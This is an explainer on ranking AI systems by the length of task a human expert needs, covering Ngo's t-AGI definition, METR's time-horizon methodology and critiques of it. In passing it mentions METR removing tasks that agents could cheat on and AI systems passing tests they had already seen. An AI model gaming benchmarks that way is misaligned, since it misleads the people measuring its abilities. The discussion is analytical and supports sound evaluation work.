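# Defining and Dating AGI by the Length of Tasks AI Can Do

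## Why AI systems are ranked by how long a task takes a person

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. For about two decades, the main question about AGI was when it would arrive, which assumes there is a single moment when a system first becomes AGI. Some researchers now rank AI systems instead by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks each system can do. A system that can do ten-minute tasks ranks below one that can do a full day's work, and the ranking doesn't require deciding whether either one is AGI.

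### Two definitions of AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 article on military technology, but it caught on only in the early 2000s. Almost every AI system at the time did one thing, such as reading zip codes or filtering spam, and the word "general" distinguished AGI from those systems.

The best-known definition of AGI, from OpenAI's 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind liked the idea of using economic value as a yardstick but saw two problems with it. Some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price. And a system creates economic value only once somebody uses it, so a law or public distaste could delay "AGI" even if the capability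 already existed.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes a rival standard based on psychology instead of the labour market. Under it, an AGI must have "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", measured with the kinds of test that psychologists give to people, covering abilities from reading and writing to speed on simple tasks. Scores run from 0% to 100%, and 100% means AGI.

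Under OpenAI's wording, a system could have a glaring gap and still qualify as long as it outperformed people at most paid work, whereas the psychometric standard allows no such gap. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of the main families of AGI definition, explains that the systems of 2025 fail the psychometric standard because it requires parity across the whole profile of abilities. Those systems were highly proficient in knowledge but had critical deficits elsewhere, including in long-term memory storage. Under this standard, a single missing ability can delay the date of AGI indefinitely, however much the others improve.

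### Why one arrival date is awkward

The differences between definitions of AGI matter largely because AI has improved unevenly. Its abilities are often called "jagged" because the same system is far above people at some tasks and below them at others. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner pointed out in 2026 that if systems had progressed from the level of a preschooler to a high schooler to a PhD graduate, they might have met all the definitions at roughly the same time.

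GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good example. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that it scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents. On ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. That same month, Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an essay in the Chinese business press, described a small San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself. The shop lost $62,000 in its first four months, partly because the AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately.

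People lose money on shops too, so the anecdote alone is weak evidence. But it fits a pattern that the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra had described in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She wrote that AI systems beat human experts on one-shot tasks but succeed less often than people on long, open-ended projects. She attributed the difference to the systems' weak learning on the job and inflexible long-term memory.

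Because abilities are this uneven, people can look at the same system and disagree about when AGI arrived or will arrive. Toner collects claims that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, and contrasts them with serious estimates that it is a decade or more away. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him "we're there". As AGI Society noted, neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and no generally accepted test exists. More evidence about Astra would not settle the argument, since each side already has real evidence for its view.

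The date of AGI also used to matter contractually, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft contained a clause that would take effect when AGI was achieved. Huxiu reports that a fixed term has replaced that clause, and that Brockman now calls AGI more a concept of mission and spirit. The principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 give AGI less weight than the 2018 charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

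Toner thinks the term "AGI" was once useful because, when every existing system was far from meeting any definition, it pointed in a clear enough direction. Now that the best systems are within the range of those definitions, she would retire the term and name particular events instead, such as the full automation of AI research. Cotra proposes another event, the arrival of a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems that, together with the chips, power plants and robots they depend on, could keep making copies of themselves if every human died. She thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years.

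Such milestones are easier to argue about than AGI, and each can have its own date. But they are less useful for comparing present systems, which requires a scale. If neither of two systems is self-sufficient, that standard rates them the same, even if one can do a month of a programmer's work and the other can barely finish an afternoon's.

### Human working time as the unit

Time is an attractive unit partly because people already use it to plan and pay for work. It works as well for writing a legal opinion as for fixing a software bug, and readers need no training to understand the difference between a ten-minute job and a two-week one.

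The ranking also has an empirical basis. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, began publishing measurements based on human task time in March 2025. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that AI systems often seemed to have the skills and knowledge for single steps but had more trouble stringing many steps together. It also found that the time human experts took on a task strongly predicted whether an AI would succeed at it. Some of the jaggedness in AI abilities therefore follows a pattern when tasks are ordered by how long they take people.

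METR's tasks are mostly software work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results and explanations that it keeps updated, METR says it expects the length of tasks AI can complete to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A system could complete a programming task that takes a person a day, yet fail at a task in another field that takes a person ten minutes. Ranking systems by time measures this unevenness in each field but doesn't reduce it.

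An hour is a unit of time, not of ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that each extra degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but no measure of AI capability has equal steps in that sense, so claims about the size of a model's improvement are shaky on any chart. The statistician William Fithian (2026) reports in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that, in the kind of data METR uses, going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. Unequal steps can leave the ranking of systems intact, but they are more likely to distort claims about the speed of progress.

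### What counts as a long task

An *agent* is an AI model that acts in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser and receiving the result of each step before it takes the next. The *scaffold* is the software that gives the model those tools, some memory and a loop in which to act. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The scaffold can greatly affect an agent's score. On the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

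*Task length* is the time a human expert needs to complete a task. METR measures it by paying skilled people, called *baseliners*, to attempt the task while being timed. They have the relevant skills but are new to the particular project, so they are most like new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who had worked on the same code for years might be much faster.

The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one and finish in an hour. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

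The length of a task can be measured in different ways. Suppose an online shop's software loses one order in every few thousand, and a programmer who has never seen the code needs four hours to find and repair the fault. An AI agent does the same job in half an hour, using sixty commands. The job could accurately be described as four hours of human work, thirty minutes of machine running time, or sixty steps.

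The numbers are invented, but the gap between the person's time and the agent's is typical. METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions. They often write a piece of code in one go where a person would go back and forth, and they look fewer things up. The agent's time also depends on its hardware. On slower computers, the thirty minutes might become an hour, though the fault in the shop's software would be just as hard to find. The number of steps has a similar weakness, since a different scaffold can combine several commands into one step. Task length therefore always means the time the person needs, which is four hours here.

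METR's headline measure is the *time horizon*, the task length at which an agent has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. This is the amount of serial human labour the AI can replace at that success rate, where "serial" means done by one person from start to finish, not added up across a team. METR (2026) published this correction in January because many readers had taken a horizon of several hours to mean that an AI could work alone for that long.

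### From training theory to measurement

In a 2020 report on when AI might transform the economy, Cotra used a quantity she called "horizon length" to estimate how much computing power training would take, not to rank finished systems. It is roughly how long a model has to act before there is a useful signal about whether it is doing well. The AI researcher Richard Ngo worked out his own framework about a year later, but shared it widely only in 2023. His *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) cites Cotra's report for the point about training, but uses the time given to human experts instead. It defines a "t-AGI" as a system that outdoes most experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. Ngo had no measurements, only a sense of where the systems of the day stood. METR has published measurements since March 2025, mostly on software, and keeps extending them. *AI R&D-relevant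 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the latest round in November 2026, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Grading quality instead of length

AGI can also be graded by skill level instead of task duration. Morris and colleagues had the same objection to a single endpoint, and modeled their "Levels of AGI" on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Their scale compares a system's performance with that of adults who have the relevant skill. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of those adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. The level below these, "Emerging", means about equal to an unskilled person, and Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT there in 2023.

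A second axis separates narrow systems from general ones. The chess computer Deep Blue was Exceptional but narrow. To earn a level as a general system, an AI has to reach it on *most* cognitive tasks. The group declined to say what share counts as most, and they proposed no benchmark. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) comes closer to a benchmark. It proposes testing ten cognitive faculties, comparing each score with those of a sample of people, and reporting the full profile of scores.

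The percentile scale keeps the tasks fixed and compares the system with increasingly skilled people. Ngo instead keeps the standard at beating most experts and makes the tasks longer. The two scales can rate the same system quite differently. Suppose a system writes a single page better than 99% of skilled writers but can't keep a book coherent. Its percentile for writing depends on the mixture of pages and books used to calculate it. A scale of task length separates the two jobs but gives little information about how good the page is.

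Ngo suspects that this second omission matters less than it seems to. He expects that the first systems to match experts on tasks of a given length will be far better than any human on tasks a hundredth as long, so systems that can do longer tasks would also do short ones better. The definition doesn't guarantee this prediction, and where it fails, a percentile would reflect differences in quality that task length does not.

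## What the t-AGI definition requires

Ngo defines a system as a *t-AGI* if, on most cognitive tasks, it "beats most human experts who are ...". A 1-hour AGI would therefore do better on most cognitive tasks than most experts given an hour for each. The definition is precise enough for a rough ranking, but it omits much of what is needed to decide whether a particular system is a 1-hour AGI.

### Most cognitive tasks

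Both uses of "most" in the definition presumably mean more than half. One commenter on *Clarifying and predicting AGI* asked whether a t-AGI had to reach the 50th percentile or the 99th, and on how many benchmarks. Another read the wording as setting both thresholds at 50%.

A system can meet the definition by beating just over half of the experts on just over half of the tasks, which is a lower bar than the wording suggests. If it loses every other contest, it wins only slightly more than a quarter of the time against a random expert in a random task. A system that beats every expert on exactly half of the tasks, and exactly half of the experts on the rest, wins three quarters of its contests but isn't a t-AGI, because it beats most experts on only half of the tasks.

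Ngo also gave no list of cognitive tasks and no rule for counting them, so programming could be one task or a thousand. One commenter suggested a fixed procedure for sampling task descriptions from a language model, which would at least let two people arrive at similar lists. But the sample would probably reflect what people write about rather than what they do at work. *A Definition of AGI* gives each of its ten abilities a weight of 10%, so speed on simple tasks counts as much as reading and writing. Those weights are debatable, but readers can see them and try others.

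### Most human experts

Ngo compares AI systems with experts because most people have little experience of most tasks. He thinks beating "most humans" at chess or coding isn't well defined or particularly relevant. He doubts that the exact cut-off for "expert" would make much difference.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a very different comparison group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The two groups suit different tasks. Every adult uses attention and memory daily, so an ordinary sample gives meaningful scores on them. Most of the same adults would produce nothing if asked to write an operating system, so their scores on that task would not be a useful comparison.

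Some people object to expert standards on principle. The 2025 post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* argues that a definition is bad if most humans don't meet it. One commenter replied that a good definition should exclude most humans, because the interesting things humanity does are the work of people who can do what most people can't. Ngo's definition is stricter than either of them suggests, because it excludes the experts too. A surgeon doesn't write better legal opinions than most lawyers, and no individual beats most specialists in most fields, so the definition describes something closer to a staff of professionals than to one clever person.

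The value of t also depends on how well the expert knows the particular job. In METR's main paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) caution that their measurements always depend on the skill and context of the people in the comparison. Suppose the people who maintain a program can do in one hour what equally skilled outsiders do in five. An AI that just beats both groups at this work performs at the 5-hour level compared with the outsiders, but at the 1-hour level compared with the maintainers. Ngo's doubt about the cut-off concerned how good an expert has to be. The expert's familiarity with the job is a separate choice, and it can change t several-fold.

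### Beating an expert

Somebody has to compare the results when the task is writing an insightful essay or giving an hour of therapy, because these tasks don't have rules that decide who won, as chess does. Ngo doesn't say who should make the comparison or what standard they should use.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* sets stricter rules for its own tests. People and AI systems get the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The test questions should stay private, and an independent party should audit the results. A commenter on Ngo's post had also worried about leaked questions, since AI systems are very good at learning to pass any test they have already seen. Ngo's definition also doesn't specify which tools the expert may use, which matters because a lawyer is harder to beat with a search engine and even harder to beat with an AI assistant.

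Some of the tasks he had in mind can't be repeated under the same conditions. The same commenter pointed out that each successful company was possible only with a certain product, in a certain market, at a certain time. An AI could do a better job than the human founders and still fail because it started two years later. A fair comparison would need many startups on each side and enough time to see which survived.

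### Time t

The time limit applies only to the human. Ngo wrote in the comments that the whole point of his framework is to compare what AIs can do "in any amount of time" with what people can do in a limited time. If a system spends a week on a legal opinion and the result is better than what most lawyers write in an hour, the system meets the 1-hour standard for that task. Ngo deliberately left out how much computing power the system uses.

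Ngo didn't say whether a month means a calendar month or a month of work. Kwa and colleagues read it as 167 working hours, about a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. Ngo's rough arithmetic in the comments fits that reading, because he counted a day as 10,000 seconds. That is the nearest power of ten to an eight-hour day (28,800 seconds). For a 24-hour day (86,400 seconds), the nearest would be 100,000.

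A less obvious ambiguity is what the time limit applies to. It could apply to any task, with the expert stopping when time runs out. A novelist given one second would produce no novel, so almost any system would win, and the bar at short time limits would be trivially low. On this reading, a longer limit can only make experts harder to beat, since a person with more time can still stop early, so every 1-day AGI would also be a 1-hour AGI.

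Alternatively, t could pick out the tasks, so that a 1-hour AGI has to win only at jobs that suit an hour. Then nothing in the definition stops a system from beating experts at day-long jobs while losing to them at snap judgments. Ngo's examples fit this reading better, because he lists different tasks for each value of t:

| Level | Some of Ngo's examples |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognising objects in images, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
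| 1 minute | Looking up facts, answering questions about a short text, blurring an image in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | Sitting an exam, writing a short article, diagnosing a patient |
| 1 day | Negotiating a business deal, developing a new app, reviewing a scientific paper |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, supervising a large project, writing a new operating system |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

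Similar activities appear at several levels. Learning the rules of a new game is a 1-hour task, becoming proficient at it takes a day, and becoming proficient in a whole new field takes a month. Writing an operating system is also a 1-month task. Hardly any expert could finish a serious one in that time, but the AI only has to beat what the expert has produced by the end of the month.

For the same reason, a system could qualify as a 1-month AGI while being worse than people at large software projects, startups and new scientific discoveries, provided that it outperformed them on most other month-long tasks. The definition therefore doesn't support Kwa and colleagues' claim that a 1-month AGI would "necessarily" exceed human performance at all three.

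Ngo predicts that the first 100t-AGIs will far exceed any human at tasks of length t. For example, assuming 40-hour weeks, the first system to beat most experts at jobs that take two and a half weeks should be far better than any living person at one-hour jobs. If he is right, people could infer a lot about a system's ability at shorter tasks from its t-AGI level.

A t-AGI also differs from a system with a time horizon of t. *What is the t-AGI framework?*, an explainer that describes AI systems as of mid-2025, treats the two as equivalent. It puts those systems at the 1-minute level and takes METR's seven-month doubling time as the time needed to go from t-AGI to 2t-AGI. One minute to one hour is about six doublings, so 1-hour AGI would be about three and a half years away. But METR's doubling time comes mostly from software tasks, and Kwa and colleagues state that their forecasts concern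 a 1-month horizon on software, not 1-month AGI.

### Groups of people and superintelligence

Ngo extends the definition to systems that are better than any single person by adding a number of people, n. A *(t,n)-AGI* beats any group of n humans who work together on a task for time t. For example, a (1 month, 10)-AGI would beat any team of ten people given a month to work.

A t-AGI has to beat most experts, whereas a (t,n)-AGI has to beat any group of n people, including the best one. A (t,1)-AGI therefore meets a higher standard than a t-AGI, since winning at a kind of task means beating the best person in the world at it. Nor are t and n interchangeable, because two thousand people with an hour each can't do a year-long job whose steps depend on one another.

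Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform all of humanity working together for a year. A commenter objected that 8 billion people can't practically collaborate on one task and asked how anyone would measure this, but nobody in the thread answered. The obvious substitute is what humanity actually produces in a year, but that would understate what a coordinated effort could do, because people spend much of the year on unrelated or competing projects. The definition is useless as a test, though it still helps to show how far beyond an individual expert "superintelligence" is supposed to reach.

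### How one system can earn different values of t

Another commenter asked how to classify a system that is a 1-second AGI at some tasks and a 1-day AGI at others. The reply defined t as the first time for which the system meets the expert level at most tasks. "First" can't be quite right, because experts are usually easiest to beat when they have the least time. The sensible choice is the longest time for which the system still beats experts at most tasks.

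An invented system shows how this works. It has very uneven abilities across five types of task:

| Type of task | Longest t at which it beats most experts |
|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 1 month |
| Software | 1 day |
| Written reports | 1 hour |
| Negotiation | 10 minutes |
| Learning unfamiliar games | 1 minute |

This example assumes that the system also wins at every shorter time, and it counts each type of task equally. At one hour the system wins at mathematics, software and reports, three of the five types. At one day it wins at only two. It is therefore a 1-hour AGI, and t is the median of the five times.

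A median doesn't change when the extremes move further out. If the system went from month-long to year-long tasks in mathematics, it would still be a 1-hour AGI. If it went from hour-long to day-long tasks in report writing, it would become a 1-day AGI, even if nothing else had changed. A chart of t over the years could therefore stay flat through large advances and then jump after a modest one.

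The required share of tasks matters just as much. If "most" meant 80%, the system would have to win at four out of five types of task and would be a 10-minute AGI. If it had to win at every type, as the psychometric definitions of AGI require, it would be a 1-minute AGI.

Even if the threshold stays at "more than half", the result depends on the mix of tasks. Someone who thinks software is too broad a category might split it into building apps, fixing bugs and managing data. If the system does each of those at the 1-day level, it wins at four of the seven types with a limit of one day, so relabeling alone makes it a 1-day AGI. Someone else might weight the original five types by how a sales office spends its time, with 30% for negotiation, 25% for unfamiliar games (standing in for unfamiliar situations in general), 20% for reports, 15% for software and 10% for mathematics. With those weights,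 the system wins at only 45% of the work at one hour, so it drops to a 10-minute AGI.

With an eight-hour day, these two mixes give values of t that differ by a factor of 48, and neither mix is unreasonable. Comparisons between systems are more reliable than the absolute value of t, as long as everybody uses the same mix, because a system that is better at every type of task can't get a lower t under any mix.

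### What an expert already knows

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised a more basic difficulty in the comments. The definition times experts from when they receive a task, so it leaves out the years they spent learning beforehand. The string theorist Edward Witten could use intuitions built up over a career to answer many questions in one second that were far beyond the AI systems of 2023, and these would count as 1-second tasks. So would choosing a chess move after looking at a position for one second, although a grandmaster playing this way could easily beat GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

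Byrnes suggested that the human should start out knowing only what people have written on the internet many times. He preferred a different measure, adapted from Cal Newport's book *Deep Work*. Newport asks how many months it would take to train a smart recent graduate to do a given task. Byrnes would replace the graduate with a person who has read the entire internet, as a language model more or less has.

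Ngo replied that training time is a poor guide, because a graduate could do some things with no training that the AI of the day couldn't do at all, such as finish a long video game or spend a month planning an event. He also thought Byrnes's examples were cherry-picked, because most human knowledge is on the internet and you have to search for questions that only Witten could answer, though he was "pretty uncertain" about this.

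To avoid the charge of cherry-picking, Byrnes proposed asking Witten to pose a question about string theory that no AI could answer, and then to answer it himself. Ngo replied that one could also ask an AI for a question that no human could answer in one second. Byrnes called the one-second limit cheating, since GPT-4 probably couldn't answer Witten's question in a thousand years. Ngo said the whole idea was to give the AI unlimited time and the human limited time. Byrnes dropped the point and conceded that he might have been hijacking the thread.

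Ngo's replies answer the Witten objection, because a t-AGI only has to win on most tasks, and questions that only one physicist can answer are a tiny fraction of any sensible list. His replies are weaker for ordinary work. A project manager who can tell at a glance which deadline will slip is using months of knowledge about that project that isn't on the internet. Professionals spend much of their day making quick judgments like this. Whether such examples are cherry-picked depends on how the tasks are sampled, which Ngo did not specify.

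### Research and summarising

Byrnes's other example was his own work on the early design of a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After a month or two of puzzling over it, he had developed a set of concepts specific to that device, and if someone proposed a laser with lower peak power, he could immediately list the consequences. His ability to answer so quickly came mostly from that earlier work.

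Ngo answered by changing the task. Spending a month on original lidar research requires a 1-month AGI, and that month includes the time spent learning. Comparing an AI with the expert on questions about the one device the expert has been studying is unfair. On questions about lidar in general, GPT-4 would probably know plenty that the expert didn't. This reply works whenever the task can include the learning. Kwa and colleagues similarly suggest that an AI with a 1-month horizon could pick up context as a new employee does.

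It also exposed a deeper disagreement about whether two tasks of the same length are similarly hard for AI. Byrnes compared a month of lidar research with summarising a 10,000-page book, which he also counted as a month's work. He expected language models to manage the summary soon, if they couldn't already, but thought they would never manage the research, which would need new algorithms. The person summarising follows a plot, and several people could share the reading, while the researcher has to build new concepts on top of other new concepts.

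Byrnes acknowledged that Ngo had never claimed AI would become able to do all month-long tasks at the same time. Ngo did accept that his framework implied a weaker claim, that AI will master these tasks closer together than one would otherwise expect. He also thought Byrnes was underrating the difficulty of summarizing a book. He expected AI to write a passable summary soon, but to take much longer to beat one that a median expert had spent a whole month on, because the expert would explore the connections between the book's ideas.

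The reply about the summary is good, and it shows how much depends on "beats". Summarizing the same book can be a day's task or a month's task, depending on how good a summary the AI has to beat. But the general claim is hard to check, because neither man said how long the gap between AI doing one month-long task and doing another would have to be for the framework to fail. An AI that wrote the summary years before it did the research therefore wouldn't clearly refute Ngo.

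### Learning a profession

The longest entry in Ngo's table is a 1-year AGI, which he says would have to beat humans at basically everything, since even longer projects can almost always be split into parts. In a comment that Ngo didn't reply to, a reader objected that people need more than a year to learn higher mathematics from scratch or to become a surgeon. An AI might be able to do every existing profession and still be unable to learn a new one, in which case people would keep a role in the economy as new kinds of work appeared.

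The definition doesn't guarantee that a 1-year AGI could finish a surgeon's training, even if it repeatedly outdid first-year students. Ngo's list for the 1-month level includes becoming proficient in a new field, so a 1-month AGI that passes that item learns more in a month than most experts would. But at the 1-year level, the AI has to outdo a person with one year of study, and a future surgeon is still a student after one year. Splitting the work up doesn't obviously help either, because each year of medical school depends on what the student learned in the years before.

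The definition also doesn't apply to a profession that doesn't exist yet, because there are no experts for the AI to beat. It applies only after some people have become good at the new work, and by then they have already done what the commenter doubted an AI could do.

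## How a task is given a length in human hours

Ngo's definition doesn't specify which tasks count, who the experts are or who judges the results. METR had to decide all three before it could time anyone, and what "a two-hour task" means on its charts depends on those decisions.

### From a task to a number of minutes

METR takes its tasks from three sources. The shortest are Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps in a programmer's work that take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script from a list of four files. Most of the rest come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), whose tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity take from about a minute to several working days. RE-Bench adds a few long problems in machine-learning research. The first task set, TH1, which Kwa and colleagues used in March 2025, had 66 tasks from SWAA, 97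 from HCAST and 7 from RE-Bench.

In one HCAST task, the worker writes a script that converts data files from one format to another. The instructions don't include the conversion rules, so the worker has to infer them from example files. Kwa and colleagues put the task's length at 56 minutes.

To measure a task's length in human hours, METR first makes sure that the task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a success test that a computer can run. It then contracts skilled people, called baseliners, to attempt the task. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. METR's data includes about four human attempts per task, according to Drew Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed it in October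 2026.

The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For three times, you multiply them together and take the cube root. This has the same effect as averaging the logarithms of the times, which is suitable because people's speeds tend to differ by a ratio. Someone who works at half the speed of a colleague takes ten minutes longer on a task the colleague finishes in ten minutes, and ten hours longer on one the colleague finishes in ten hours. Lewis notes that psychologists generally find completion times to be roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve.

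Suppose four people attempt a task. Three succeed, in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, and the fourth gives up after four hours. Only the three successful times count towards the task's length. They multiply to 216,000, and the cube root of that is 60, so this is a one-hour task. An ordinary average of the same times would be 70 minutes, because the 120-minute time has more influence on it.

The fourth attempt has no completion time, which is a reason to leave it out, but doing so makes the task look shorter than it is for a typical baseliner. The attempt shows only that this person would have needed more than four hours, if they could have finished at all. Had they succeeded just after the four-hour mark, the geometric mean of all four times would have been 85 minutes, and any later finish would have raised it.

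Baseliners fail often enough to affect what a task's recorded length means. When they are scored the same way as AI agents, their 50% time horizon is only about an hour and a half, a figure Lewis cites. The recorded length of an eight-hour task therefore describes only the people who completed it, who may well be a minority of those who tried.

### What counts as one task

METR's tasks are meant to be coherent pieces of work that can't be "trivially split into independent pieces". The thousand one-hour mathematics problems can be split this way, and so can a search for a few facts in ten million words of text. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 17 working weeks to read the text. A thousand people, or a thousand copies of an AI, could each read ten thousand words and finish in 40 minutes.

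Without this rule, anyone could lengthen a task by adding more of the same, and an AI that was reliable at one-hour problems could be credited with a horizon of any length. The word "trivially" still leaves room for judgment. In Byrnes's example of summarising a 10,000-page book, several people could share the reading, but someone would then have to work out how the ideas in different parts fit together. So only part of the month he allowed for the job counts as a single long task in METR's sense.

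Near-duplicates cause a similar problem across the whole task set. The 228 tasks in TH1.1, the version METR introduced in January 2026, fall into 79 families of related tasks. If every task counted equally, a family with many variants would dominate the results. METR therefore divides the weight of each task by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones.

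### Whose hours they are

The baseliners are new to each project, and METR acknowledges that its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take. Lewis reports that METR's engineers were about ten times faster than the baseliners at some tasks that had come up in maintaining METR's own code.

METR chose the outsider's time partly for fairness. Like the outsider, an AI agent starts with only the instructions and files it is given, so comparing it with the maintainer would mix up skill with memory of the project. The choice is also practical, because METR needs several people for each task and few people know any given piece of code well.

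### The shortage of measured long tasks

When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1, it removed 15 tasks and added 73 HCAST tasks that had since passed its quality checks. It also revised 53 others and gave 26 of those a new human time. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to cheat on.

The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those with measured human times fell from six to five. The other 26 have estimated lengths. Where METR has no reliable completion times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking that the task worked.

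Nguyen and Fithian estimate that 29% of all the tasks, or about 66, have no measured time. If 26 of those are among the longest 31, roughly one in five of the shorter tasks has an estimated length, compared with more than four in five of the long ones. Lengths are therefore least certain for the long tasks, which matter most for judging the newest models.

Measuring more long tasks would be expensive. Four successful attempts at a 16-hour task take 64 hours of skilled work, and an attempt that fails on the second day costs nearly as much as a success but adds no completion time.

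Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that the long tasks "more often have guesstimated (rather than measured) human completion times". Although she worked at METR by then, she said she didn't take its figure for the newest model literally. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

TH2, the task set behind the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The summary describes the human times for the longer tasks as estimates, so adding them extends the range of task lengths but doesn't by itself make those lengths more certain.

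Open-ended work is harder to time. For the November update, AI models also designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored for usefulness. A baseliner's attempt at that job would need a human judge too. A stricter judge would count fewer attempts as successes, and the successful ones would probably take longer, so the length of the task would depend partly on the judge.

### How much errors in the human times matter

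METR's standard analysis treats the human time for each task as if it were known exactly. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) instead carries the uncertainty in these times through to the final results. It accounts for the small number of attempts per task, failed attempts, and tasks that no human completed.

The doubling time, which is how long the best horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. As in the example with four attempts, counting failures makes tasks longer, which also lengthens the horizons of the AIs that complete them.

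ErnestScribbler also tried a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people. It moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of two hours could really be anything from 52 minutes to 4.6 hours. This error barely affects the doubling time. If every task takes 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon is too low by the same factor, so METR's trend line would move up by about 1.2 doublings, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's wouldn't change.

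An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one plausible case, in which METR's stronger baseliners worked on its harder tasks. Suppose average programmers timed the one-hour tasks, and people who work twice as fast timed the eight-hour ones. Average programmers would have needed 16 hours for the longer tasks. If an AI progressed from the first group of tasks to the second, METR would count three doublings, but average programmers' times would give four, so METR would underestimate the speed of progress.

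METR says its baseliners on software tasks had more experience than those on machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, so their skill varies across the set. That doesn't establish that the more skilled baseliners got the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

The choice of worker probably affects the absolute numbers more than any of these corrections. Counting failed attempts lengthens a horizon by less than 50%, whereas the times taken by METR's own engineers and by outsiders differed by a factor of ten, at least on code the engineers knew well.

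### Whether each doubling is an equal step

METR's standard method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount, whether from two minutes to four or from two hours to four.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and 26 AI models. They used item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams. It gives each model an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *d*, and estimates both from which models succeeded at which tasks. In the theory's simplest form, the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(*d* − *a*)). When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time, and when ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time. A task that only the strongest models can do gets a high difficulty even if people can do it quickly.

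Nguyen and Fithian then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time, instead of the straight line on a logarithmic scale that METR's method uses. The curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. They found that a model with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have much more similar chances of success, on tasks of every length, than models whose horizons differ by the same ratio elsewhere on the scale.

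To check that the bend was real, they fitted the curves to some of the task families and predicted the results on the others. Their method had a better average score than the straight line on all twelve accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. Some of the revised horizons for those models fell outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the methods gave nearly the same horizons.

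So equal ratios are roughly equal steps for tasks between half an hour and about 30 hours, where TH1.1 ends. The flat stretch mostly affects the history of progress in the GPT-4 period, and affects the horizons of the latest models much less. It could also be a peculiarity of METR's tasks in that range, because Nguyen and Fithian took the tasks and their human times as given.

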